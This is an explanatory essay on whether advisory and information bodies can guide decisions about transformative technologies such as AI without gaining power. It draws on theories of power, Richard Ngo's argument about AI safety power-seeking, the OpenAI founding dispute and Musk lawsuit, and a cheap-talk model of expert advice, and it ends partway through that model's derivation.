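# Can advisory and information institutions guide decisions about transformative technology without gaining power?

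## What advisory institutions are, and what it means to gain power

Advisory and information institutions study questions and report what they find, but cannot make anyone act on it. They have played a part in decisions about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All three are transformative technologies, meaning technologies that can change how societies live, fight or govern as much as the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons did. Few politicians can judge these technologies without help, so much depends on whom they listen to and why.

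Suppose a committee of biologists works out that a common laboratory technique could produce a virus that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. The committee can write a report, brief ministers and talk to newspapers, but it cannot close a laboratory or arrest anybody. If laboratories keep using the technique anyway, the committee's work will not have reduced the danger. It might then ask for a say in who gets research money, or for a rule that no experiment starts without its approval. Either would make the committee harder to ignore, but would also give other people a reason to fear it or try to take it over. Whether such a committee can guide the decision without gaining power depends partly on what counts as power, which is harder to define than it seems.

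### Bodies that advise and bodies that bind

An advisory institution assesses evidence or recommends action but cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. For example, a panel of doctors may publish dietary guidelines that recommend eating less salt, but people are free to ignore them. An information institution produces forecasts, measurements or tests for others to use, with or without recommendations. A weather service, for instance, forecasts a gale and leaves fishing crews to decide whether to sail. An authoritative body, such as a building department that can refuse a permit for a new garage, makes decisions that bind others by law, by treaty or because it controls something they need. Authority is a recognised right to make such binding decisions.

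Organisations often do more than one of these jobs, and a body can move from one to another without changing its name or charter. For example, a surveyor's report on a house is only advice to the buyer, but if no bank will lend without a good report, the surveyor has something close to a veto. This is gatekeeping, where others in practice need an adviser's approval or estimate before they can act.

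### Dahl's definition, and why it is too wide

The standard starting point in political science dates from 1957, when Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl turned this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is the difference:

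M = p₁ − p₂

In one of Dahl's examples, a professor wants a student to read a certain book over the holidays. The chance that the student reads it is about one in a hundred. A polite request doesn't change that, so polite requests give the professor no power over the student's holiday reading. When the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M, the difference between the two chances, is 0.98.

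The same calculation applies to the weather service. If crews stay in port 95 times in a hundred when the service warns of a gale, but would stay only five times in a hundred without the warning, M is 0.90, slightly below the figure for the professor's threat. Dahl warned that powers over different people and different acts have no common scale, so the two figures do not show whether the forecasters or the professor had more power. M measures only the change in behaviour, so it does not distinguish the professor, who threatened someone, from the forecasters, who told the crews something true about the wind.

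Dahl wanted to define the primitive notion behind power, influence, control and authority. He used the words interchangeably when it suited him, but granted that people need to distinguish them for many other purposes. Studying advice is one of those purposes, because if every successful piece of advice is an exercise of power, then by definition no adviser can guide a decision without power, and there is no need to examine any cases.

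### A narrower definition

Two later writers supply what is missing. The first, the social theorist Steven Lukes, distinguishes power from influence in *Power* (2005), an expanded edition of a 1974 book. For Lukes, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. When people affect each other significantly but their interests do not conflict, he calls this influence. The forecasters therefore have influence over the crews, because helping the crews avoid drowning serves the crews' interests.

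Lukes also broadened where to look for power. Dahl and his followers studied open disputes and recorded who won. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that some people get their way by keeping an awkward issue from coming up for decision. Lukes added that power can also shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance. These less visible kinds of power matter a great deal for advisers, who seldom win votes but often influence what a meeting discusses and what those present believe.

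If power is defined in terms of interests, an adviser sure of its own judgement could override everybody and claim that it exercised no power because it was serving their real interests. Lukes conceded that this line of thought can look like a "paternalist licence for tyranny". His safeguard is that B, not A, identifies B's interests, and does so while choosing with some autonomy and independently of A's power, for instance through democratic participation. He did not settle whether rational persuasion is itself a form of power, saying "both yes and no". A does cause B to change course, but B has accepted A's reasons, so it seems odd to say that A has overpowered B.

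In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit adds that someone can have power without using it. He defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a kindly one. He describes a person facing a set of open doors, with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at his own discretion. The person can walk through any door, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. In Pettit's account, misrepresenting what lies behind a door also counts as shutting it, whether by deception or by manipulating how the person understands the options. An adviser who could mislead a minister at little risk therefore has some control over the minister, even without having lied.

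Power, then, is the ability to secure an outcome that others would refuse if they were informed and free to do so. This definition takes "ability" from Pettit's doorkeeper and the test of informed refusal from Lukes's safeguard. Influence is changing what others decide by changing what they believe, while they stay free to check and refuse. Accumulating power means gaining more control over money, access, sanctions or exclusive information that others depend on. It does not depend on motives, and neither does what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls structural power-seeking, a tendency to take actions that significantly increase one's power.

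On these definitions, authority and power usually occur together, since the building department can stop a garage that the owner, fully informed, still wants. But each can exist without the other. Two teams that both want a fair match give a referee authority without any conflict of interests, so Lukes would not call that power. An adviser, meanwhile, may gain power without anybody having given it the right to decide anything.

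Some theorists would reject this approach. Talcott Parsons tied power to the pursuit of collective goals, and Hannah Arendt defined it as the human ability to act in concert. In Arendt's sense, a good flood forecast creates power, because a town that trusts it can evacuate together. Lukes replies that such definitions cover "power to" but leave out "power over", which has been the main concern of people who worry about power. The disagreement is partly about words. Advice can make a whole society more capable, but the worry about advisers is about "power over".

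### Three hard examples

An adviser that everyone follows because it is always right can have complete influence without having power. For example, a flood office has never made a mistake, and the mayor evacuates the riverside whenever the office recommends it. Dahl's M is close to 1, but the mayor would make the same choice with full information, can look up the office's record, and may say no.

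That can change. After twenty years without a mistake from the office, the mayor may have let her own engineers go and stopped reading the reports. The office could then have a neighbourhood evacuated for a bad reason, and nobody would stop it, at least the first time. Any trusted adviser has a little power of this sort, and it stays small because abusing it is risky. For Pettit, domination depends on whether someone can interfere with little or no difficulty or danger. A flood office that abused its position would be in considerable danger, because the whole town can see the next morning whether the river rose. An adviser on a technology whose dangers may take decades to appear, or may appear only once, would not be checked so quickly. It would also find it harder to earn a reputation for being right honestly.

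A perfect record would not entitle the office to command, either. Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy", and observes that most people reject the claim that superior knowledge warrants political authority, though it is harder to say exactly why the claim is mistaken. Even if the mayor always follows the office's advice, it takes a further argument to show that the mayor must follow it.

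People may follow an adviser because nobody else has the data. Suppose one office holds the only accident records for a country's chemical plants. When it reports that the plants are safe, the ministry has no other data to check the report against. Keith Harris, in *Epistemic Domination*, calls this situation epistemic domination, meaning that one side can control what evidence the other side sees, and the other cannot do the same in return. His plainest example is a parent who chooses a young child's books, school and company, while the child controls very little of what the parent knows. In a couple who rely on each other for information, neither dominates, because each can mislead the other.

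The records office holds power even if its staff are honest, because for both Harris and Pettit it is enough that the office could get its way where the ministry would have refused if it had seen the files. The ministry may control the office's budget, but that is a poor check when the ministry cannot tell which reports deserve punishment. Harris treats domination as a matter of degree, and it typically shrinks as other sources gain control over the same person's evidence. A second set of records or a rival team of inspectors would therefore turn much of the office's power back into influence.

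In *On Epistemic Domination*, published on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association) in December 2025, Harris wrote that specialists effectively control much of the public's evidence about their fields, and that some epistemic domination is all but inevitable. This imbalance can hurt specialists too, because people who realise how far their evidence depends on others may stop trusting it, even when those others are competent and well-meaning. Harris expects more transparency, and more attention to scientists' differing interests, to reduce the suspicion. They probably would, but without necessarily reducing the domination. If the records office published all its files and no outsider had the training to read them, it would look less powerful but keep nearly all its power.

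*An adviser can say nothing false and still choose which questions get asked.* A panel reviews a new pesticide for a regional council. It studies whether residues harm people who eat the crop and finds that they do not, but it never looks at the workers who spray the fields. Every sentence in the report is correct, the council approves the pesticide, and the workers fall ill. Harris notes that truthful material can be highly misleading when it is carefully edited, especially without its context, and on Pettit's account misleading people about their options is a way of taking an option away. Bachrach and Baratz would also recognise this as power, because someone kept the workers' safety off the agenda.

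But every inquiry leaves things out, and a definition that made every inquiry an exercise of power would repeat Dahl's difficulty. Whether a panel has power depends on whether the council could have put the question the panel left out, to this panel or to another, and whether the answer would have changed the council's mind. If the council sets the terms of reference and can go elsewhere, the panel has influence. If the panel alone decides what anyone will study, it has power, though it may not know it. The panel's intentions are a fair test of its honesty, but they seem the wrong test of its power. The political theorist Keith Dowding argued in *Power and Persuasion* (2015) that two conditions distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation: reasons common to both sides, and the intentions of the persuader. A panel that skipped the workers because it expected the answer to rule out the pesticide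 fails on intention, while a panel that never thought of them does not, yet the council is equally uninformed in both cases. The harm also extends beyond the single decision. *Manipulation in Politics* connects the worry about manipulation to the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. Legitimacy here means that those affected accept that a body is entitled to its role.

In all three examples the remedy is to let the other side check and refuse. This is in tension with the independence people also want from advisers. *What is arbitrary power? (2017)* distinguishes three accounts of the kind of power that dominates: power without constraints, power that those subject to it do not control, and power that nothing forces to track their interests. The article raises objections to all three. On the second account an independent adviser looks suspect because the government does not control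 it. But an adviser is captured when those it advises, assesses or is paid by control its findings, so a government that controlled the findings would have captured the adviser. The solution, if there is one, is for the people advised to control the adviser's position (its remit, its term and their own right to a second opinion) but not its conclusions.

### Four questions to put to any adviser

Dahl's conditions for a power relation work just as well for testing whether advice influenced a decision. The advice must come before the decision, the adviser must have some connection to the decision-makers, and they must have been unlikely to make the same decision anyway. Dahl describes a company whose president announces every new policy and is immediately obeyed, until someone discovers that the head of sales had suggested each policy to him first. Dated memos and early drafts can reveal this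 kind of earlier advice. The third condition rules out an adviser who looks influential only because he guesses what the minister wants and recommends it. This condition is the hardest to test because we can't observe what the decision-makers would have done without the advice, so p₂ is always an estimate. Their plans before they heard the advice are good evidence, as is what similar governments did without it.

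Officials may follow advice because it convinced them, because they would lose money or votes by ignoring it, because the law obliges them to, or because it helps them justify a decision they had already made. Only the first is influence in the strict sense. Signs of it are that the officials could explain the reasons in their own words, and that they disputed some recommendations and rejected others. To tell why officials followed the advice, it also helps to know what happened to people who refused.

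The evidence of whether an adviser gained or lost power is mostly mundane and public: its budget, staff, access to secret material, laws that oblige others to consult it, and sole possession of some data. A rise in reputation counts as a gain in power only if others lose the ability to check or refuse its advice. Since power can exist unused, we have to consider what an adviser could have done as well as what it did. The political scientist Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, complained that nobody can study non-events because there are infinitely many of them. He also suggested narrowing them to outcomes that a significant number of people wanted and did not get. For an adviser, those would be the studies people asked for and never received.

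Governments have abolished advisory bodies, cut their budgets, copied them, and given them the power to issue orders. Statutes, appropriations and lists of appointments usually show which of these happened. If a series of new members comes from the industry a body reviews, that is a reason to check whether the industry has captured it. The reasons for a government's decision are harder to establish. A government that closes an office a year after an unwelcome report may have done so because of the report or to save money, and the best evidence is often whether more agreeable offices survived the same round of cuts.

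## The argument that plans to gain power provoke resistance, tested on AI companies

Suppose a committee of biologists that wants to stop a dangerous laboratory technique gives up on advice and asks for a veto over experiments. Other scientists may agree with everything in the committee's report and still oppose the veto, because they don't know how the committee will use it in five years. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, campaigners and donors who want to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, keeps running into this kind of opposition. Many of its members worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

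### Ngo's argument

Ngo claims that this community is structurally power-seeking. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control how developers shape the values of AI systems. They prefer to hire and fund people who share their worries, and they recruit students. They also try to keep some research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from becoming public. Ngo doesn't call them selfish, and he concedes that getting anything done requires some power-seeking.

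Ngo thinks the AI safety movement seeks power more than most advocacy groups do. In his view, its members judge actions by results, and power helps with almost any result. They also feel that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late, so they think a central plan is necessary. And they focus on a small elite with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and the danger is abstract. Ngo gives no measurements for this comparison, and environmental groups also raise money, recruit students and court ministers. But the rest of his argument doesn't depend on the comparison, since a group can provoke resistance without seeking more power than other lobbies do.

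Ngo next claims that the world has strong defences against anyone who seems to be gaining power. He lists several examples of backlash, including public criticism of companies that keep their models private, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, and newspaper stories that treat AI safety as a conspiracy. He also cites AI ethics researchers' complaint about whose values AI systems will follow, and the rise of a movement that wants faster progress and open-source AI. People often judge a policy by its net effect on the balance of power, even when the arguments for it are good. Ngo thinks this habit is sensible because people who want power can usually find a respectable argument for it afterwards.

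Finally, he expects the results of power-seeking strategies to vary more and more. Someone who took AGI seriously early could invest money, time and contacts to gain far more power later. But as AI becomes more important, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in, so a strategy that depends on winning them will become harder to carry out.

Ngo proposes that the community pay more attention to legitimacy, by informing the public or by designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He also wants it to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI, since he expects the worry to spread as AI improves. In a later addition, which he thought might matter most in practice, he advised people to stop believing that it is their job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who must ensure an outcome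 has to control everyone who might spoil it. Those people resist, which makes the person seeking control more anxious and more controlling, and this provokes more resistance. Ngo suggests that people instead make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

Ngo worked for OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and he said so at the top. OpenAI might well benefit if its critics sought less influence, so a sceptical reader could discount his advice for the same reason he gives for discounting other people's.

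### The argument as premises

Ngo said he mainly wanted people to notice these dynamics, and he did not press for any particular response. To get from his observations to a conclusion about what anyone should do, the argument needs four premises:

1. Control of a decisive technology, one that gives its holder a lasting advantage over everyone else, is largely rivalrous. The more control one group has, the less is left for others.
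2. Outsiders cannot verify the motives of a group that seeks this control.
3. They therefore judge the group's plan by its effect on the balance of power.
4. Their resistance costs the plan more than the extra power gains it.

If all four are true, a group that wants the technology to turn out well should not try to control it. A body that only informs is then better placed than one that seeks a veto, because it takes control from nobody and people can check its findings without trusting its motives. This advantage disappears if nobody else can check its findings, as with the office that held the only accident records for a country's chemical plants. The argument shows only that such a body will meet less resistance, and the reason may be that nobody is listening to it.

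The fourth premise concerns amounts, so an example with numbers helps. Say the biologists have a 40% chance of stopping the technique through advice alone. With a veto that nobody resisted, the chance would be 60%, but if other scientists fought the veto and discredited the committee, it would fall to 10%. If q is the probability of that fight, the chance of success when the committee seeks a veto is:

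0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.6 − 0.5q

Seeking the veto is better than advice as long as q, the chance of a fight, is below 0.4. It lowers the chance of success to 35% if q is 0.5, and raises it to 45% if q is 0.3. Real committees don't know these numbers and will often disagree about them.

Ngo's own view is milder than the fourth premise. He thinks it's easy to overrate the harm from bad publicity, and that avoiding it is often worse than receiving it. But he worries that damage to a reputation builds up and divides people into "us" and "them", which makes it harder for either side to find out what is true.

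### Objections to the premises

People can share power in ways that leave all of them better off. Two companies that let inspectors into each other's laboratories both lose some secrecy, but both can stop rushing out of fear of what the other is doing. This is a good reason to call power "largely rivalrous" rather than entirely so. But an offer to share power is persuasive only to the extent that the other side believes the sharing will last. The Soviet Union lacked that confidence in 1946 when it rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. A few people can also keep control of a technology while sharing its benefits with everyone.

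A safeguard can make people's motives matter less without revealing them. If a charity's treasurer agrees that every cheque needs a second signature, that rule protects the money whether or not the treasurer is honest. Some groups have earned trust over decades through measures like this and by publishing their accounts, but that doesn't necessarily show that their motives can be verified.

Good motives may not be enough. Ngo's talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) used environmentalism as a warning. He claimed that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that the laws they fought for held up clean energy. He asked his audience to take his more provocative claims at about 80% strength, but even that seems too high for the claim about causing climate change, since companies were burning coal, oil and gas long before anyone campaigned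 against reactors. Still, a well-meaning movement can do serious harm once it has influence over whole economies, so outsiders have reason to be careful even with people whose intentions they trust.

Resistance may also be weak or come too late. Large foundations and think tanks influence governments all the time, and most people barely notice. In the same talk, Ngo said that the world has no defences against the gradual growth of bureaucracy, because bureaucracies spread responsibility so thinly that nobody is in a position to object. If he is right, people resist visible attempts to gain power much more than slow ones, which limits the third premise. An adviser who becomes a gatekeeper through small procedural changes may never face a backlash, so a lack of opposition is poor evidence that an adviser lacks power.

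Ngo concedes that every achievement takes some power, which is a difficulty for the fourth premise. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to one of his posts, describes technical AI safety as politically naive and recommends working with money and power. Ngo's concession rules out the simplest version of the argument, on which any gain in power is a mistake. It leaves open how much power a plan needs, and whether other people can check how those who hold that power use it. In his 2025 talk, Ngo compared the task to writing the US Constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and concentrated power. He thought giving one agency a veto over AI systems would not be enough, and wanted checks and balances that both sides of the argument could trust.

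A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* accepted its factual claims but gave it a score of zero, and raised an objection to informing the public. The reviewer argued that American voters are so divided into two camps that any prominent issue becomes polarized, and that only a change in the voting system, such as proportional representation, would alter this. On this view, advocates of AI safety need public attention to get laws passed, but that attention turns half the country against them. The objection applies equally to a body that wants no power, because even a careful report on AI risk could become identified with one party within a week of publication.

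*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* argues more hopefully that courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they would be more willing to stand up to an executive that was grabbing power if people understood their own interests better. For example, if everyone could see that a better-funded Congress was in their interest, Congress would be more likely to vote itself the money. The paper acknowledges that an executive might become strong enough to act first and ignore the outcry. Its argument also assumes that everyone comes to understand their interests, whereas the reviewer worries that one side will learn from a report while the other comes to distrust it. The reviewer's account is explicitly about the United States, and the public may be easier to inform in countries with other voting systems.

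### Placing allies in companies and government

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, has a different complaint about plans to gain power. *Designing the DIP*, which explains the group's "Direct Institutional Plan", objects that putting trusted people into positions of influence is undemocratic. That would be true even if the strategy succeeded without resistance, because citizens would have had no say.

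Its main target is Open Philanthropy, a large donor associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. According to ControlAI, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in exchange for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation. When that influence seemed to fade, Karnofsky helped found Anthropic, a rival AI company. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and her brother Dario runs it. Karnofsky later joined the company too.

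Open Philanthropy gave more than $80 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. CSET placed several fellows in the Department of Commerce under President Biden and at least one special adviser in the White House. Open Philanthropy also gave a grant to start the Horizon Institute, which pays for fellows to work in congressional offices, executive agencies and think tanks. ControlAI concludes that Open Philanthropy's leaders alone decide who counts as trustworthy. It also complains that there are few influential jobs, so groups with the same goals end up competing for them and undermining one another.

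ControlAI is a critic promoting a rival plan, but it does report the reasoning behind the placements. Karnofsky and his associates believe that somebody will build superintelligence soon, so it seems better for cautious people to build it and advise on it. A defender could add that a senator who accepts a Horizon fellow has agreed to the arrangement and can ignore the fellow's advice. By the definitions used here, that fellow has influence, while a board member who can vote on a company's plans has authority.

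The defence works well for any single fellow but less well for the whole programme. A senator who doubts a fellow's advice can ask someone else, but if one donor has trained or paid most of the people in Washington who understand AI, that donor may have trained or paid the second adviser too. Harris's point about domination applies here, because the senator relies on an independent source of evidence for protection. Whether Open Philanthropy is such a donor depends on what share of Washington's AI experts it has funded, and ControlAI lists placements without giving a share.

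ControlAI's alternative is to lobby legislators openly for national bans and an international agreement to enforce them. The group wants governments to use a great deal of power, but legislators can refuse, and the public can read what it is asking for. It also criticises AI testing organisations for having no way to make companies respond to the dangers they find.

### How the founders of AI companies saw one another

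Ngo noted in passing that AI safety advocates helped found three leading AGI companies. The history of those companies is a good test of the premises, because the founders of each new company worried about someone else controlling AI, and many of their private emails are now public.

DeepMind, the oldest of the companies, started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces this message and the ones that followed. Its contents come from court exhibits and OpenAI's own blog posts, so both sides of a lawsuit helped choose them, and they may not show everything the founders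 thought.

Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with everything. Because the plan gave control to five men, its promise to share the benefits of AI with everyone is less reassuring than it sounds. Nobody in the exchange asked how the plan would look to the rest of the world.

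OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015. Greg Brockman, another founder, had hoped it would enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift the discussion towards humanity winning rather than any one company. DeepMind seems not to have seen it as neutral. On launch day Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined OpenAI, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news, given the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

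These messages show that the founders believed the first premise. They did not expect Google to share AGI, and they thought whoever built it first would have an enormous advantage. By July 2017, fear of being second had changed what they wanted for themselves. In an email that month, Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, wanted to expand from 600 specialised processors to 5,000 and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI would have a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI began. OpenAI (2024) published the email in a timeline of the dispute.

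#### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

According to OpenAI, everyone including Musk agreed that summer that the non-profit needed a for-profit company to raise the billions it needed. They fell out over who would control the company. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit, but its exhibits include a September 2017 message in which Shivon Zilis, the go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent.

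On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". *OpenAI Email Archives* quotes them as writing that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They shared this fear, so they thought it a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes another passage, in which they reminded Musk that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but wrote that he had shown them during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him.

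The email contains the second and third premises almost word for word. Brockman and Sutskever had worked with Musk for nearly two years and still couldn't be sure what he wanted, so they judged the structure by what it would let him do. Like Pettit, they objected to the doorkeeper's position even if he never shut a door. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they also told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Since even colleagues on the same small project had to ask about motives, outsiders had little chance of knowing them.

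Musk answered within hours. "This is the final straw," he wrote in an email published in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, telling them either to go off on their own or to continue as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI says that in January 2018 he told them they would certainly fail unless they merged with Tesla, his car company. He left the board that year after what Fortune (2023) called a power struggle. In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped returns, and Altman became its chief executive.

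#### Two more companies

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company that would put safety first. ControlAI treats this as the second attempt by the same donors to put responsible people in charge of AGI. Anthropic's founders would presumably say they were trying to do properly what OpenAI was doing badly. In both descriptions, a group decided that an important technology would be safer in its own hands.

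Musk started xAI in March 2023. Ngo had described Musk's platform as decentralization, with an AI that would seek the truth and loosen anyone's control over information. When commenters objected that Musk would himself gain from centralization, Ngo said he should have distinguished what people stand for in public from what they really want. Though Ngo follows the field closely, he could only guess at Musk's motives. He guessed that the real strategy was to favour decentralization until Musk could centralize power himself, but he thought this was probably too cynical and believed that part of Musk was sincere.

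### Where the lawsuit stands

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of "stealing a charity". He also named Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, as a defendant. He sought up to $150 billion in damages and asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement had required the company to remain purely non-profit, and that advanced AI cost too much to develop on donations, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

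On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case, including the claims against Microsoft. The jury concluded that Musk had known for years about OpenAI's shift toward commercial business, which put his claims outside California's three-year limit, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit, says court never ruled on core allegations*. The court never decided whether OpenAI had violated its charitable mission.

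Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that by the summer his company xAI had a separate appeal before the same court, in a trade secrets case that a lower court had dismissed twice. OpenAI's lead lawyer described the main lawsuit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

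The verdict therefore doesn't show who was right in 2017. The lawsuit is still useful evidence, because each side explains the other's conduct as a bid for power or money. Musk says that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves, while they say that he wanted control and sued when he didn't get it. A third party would need to know their private motives to tell which story was true, and in practice would probably ask who gains if Musk wins.

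### Regulatory capture and election money

In October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture here means that a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage, for instance by supporting safety requirements that only large companies can afford. Sacks was not neutral, since he opposed the state AI laws that Anthropic favoured. Dario Amodei rejected the accusation later that month and pointed out that a California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

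Ngo's essay gives reason to expect an exchange like this one. Anthropic had given reasons for regulation, and Sacks asked in response who would profit from it. Amodei's best answer was also about structure, because anyone can look up the law's revenue threshold but not Anthropic's intentions. The threshold weakens the charge that the law would crush start-ups, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic gains in other ways, such as a reputation for responsibility or a role in drafting the next law.

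Both sides have since put money into the 2026 US elections. In August 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, announced more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who had once hoped OpenAI would be a neutral group. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

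Leicht, in *The Flood*, warns that political money galvanises opponents and raises suspicion when it is too concentrated and visible. He says that prominent spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI at all. That kind of resistance is especially harmful for anyone who wants an informed public, since people can't argue with politicians who say nothing about AI. Leicht still wants the money, but he would spread it across many organisations and both parties, and he complains that a handful of groups with similar tactics dominate AI safety advocacy in Washington. If he is right, the resistance a group meets depends on how concentrated its spending is as well as on the total. Americans vote in November, so there are no results yet to show which side's money backfired.

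### What resistance cost

The second and third premises fit this history well. Founders, rivals and officials repeatedly failed to establish one another's motives and argued about who would end up in control. But Musk also judged DeepMind by what he took to be its philosophy, and Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman about his goals. People do try to guess motives, and they look at the balance of power when the guess seems unreliable.

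The first premise remains open. Everyone involved acted as if control of AGI would be rivalrous, and they did compete for staff and processors. But several companies now build advanced AI, and none of them controls it alone. That could change if one company got far enough ahead. Or AI could turn out to resemble electricity, which made whole societies more powerful without giving control of them to the people who built the first generators.

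The fourth premise holds up worst, at least if we measure success by power. Musk's bid for OpenAI failed because his colleagues resisted it. But OpenAI survived DeepMind's counteroffers, Musk's departure and a lawsuit that threatened its structure, and in 2026 investors valued it at more than $850 billion. Anthropic and xAI also grew into large companies despite suspicion. So far, the power these three companies have gained far outweighs the harm resistance has done them.

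The answer is less clear if we measure success by what the founders said they wanted. In March 2016 Brockman suggested that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check, and by that standard a field with several rivals is a partial success. But Altman had also called safety "a first-class requirement", and each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Musk told his colleagues in early 2016 to fill the company with "a high sense of urgency" because of DeepMind. Companies founded to keep AI in safe hands may have intensified the race, though we can't know how much of that would have happened anyway. Altman's original argument was that somebody would build AGI regardless, and the money at stake makes that plausible.

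The companies also cannot show how a body that only provided information would have fared, because all four set out to build the technology. OpenAI came closest in its first months, when it gave its research away, but even then its founders regarded openness as temporary. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, to which Musk replied only "Yup".

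## When to ask an expert for advice and when to hand over the decision

Ngo's argument is about what happens when people resist a plan to gain power. But even a government that meets no resistance has to choose whether to ask experts for advice and then decide for itself, or to let the experts decide. Economists have compared these options with simple mathematical models. Their best-known result is that letting the experts decide is better, as long as the experts want nearly the same thing as the government. This assumes that the experts' aims stay the same once they have authority, which may well be false.

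### How much an adviser can say

Suppose a minister has to decide how strict the safety rules for virus laboratories should be. The right level depends on how dangerous the experiments are, which a committee of biologists knows and the minister does not. The committee worries slightly more about accidents than she does, so whatever the facts are, it would prefer slightly stricter rules than she would choose if she knew them too.

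Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed situations of this kind. In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Messages cost nothing and the receiver cannot check them, so economists call them "cheap talk". A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version, which fits the minister and the committee as follows:

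- The state t is the level of strictness that would suit the minister best if she knew all the facts. Before she hears from the committee, she thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
- The minister chooses a level y, which can be any number. Her loss is (y − t)², so an error twice as large hurts her four times as much.
- The committee's loss is (y − t − b)², because it wants a level b above the minister's ideal. This b is the adviser's bias, and both sides know how large it is.

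Without advice, the minister's best choice is 0.5, the middle of the range. Her expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

She cannot simply ask the committee for the true figure and believe the answer. If b is 0.1 and the true state is 0.4, a committee that expected her to believe it would report 0.5 and get exactly the rules it wanted. She would expect this and stop trusting its figures. The lecturer's example is an adviser who favours military intervention. He tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, rather than that he likes interventions.

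Some information can still get through if the committee gives only a rough answer. Say it reports "low" when the state is below some point s and "high" when it is above. A minister who hears "low" picks the middle of the lower interval, s/2, and one who hears "high" picks the middle of the upper interval, (1 + s)/2. The committee will report truthfully only if it has no preference between those two decisions when the state is exactly s. Its ideal level there is s + b, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

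s + b = ½ × [s/2 + (1 + s)/2], which gives s = ½ − 2b

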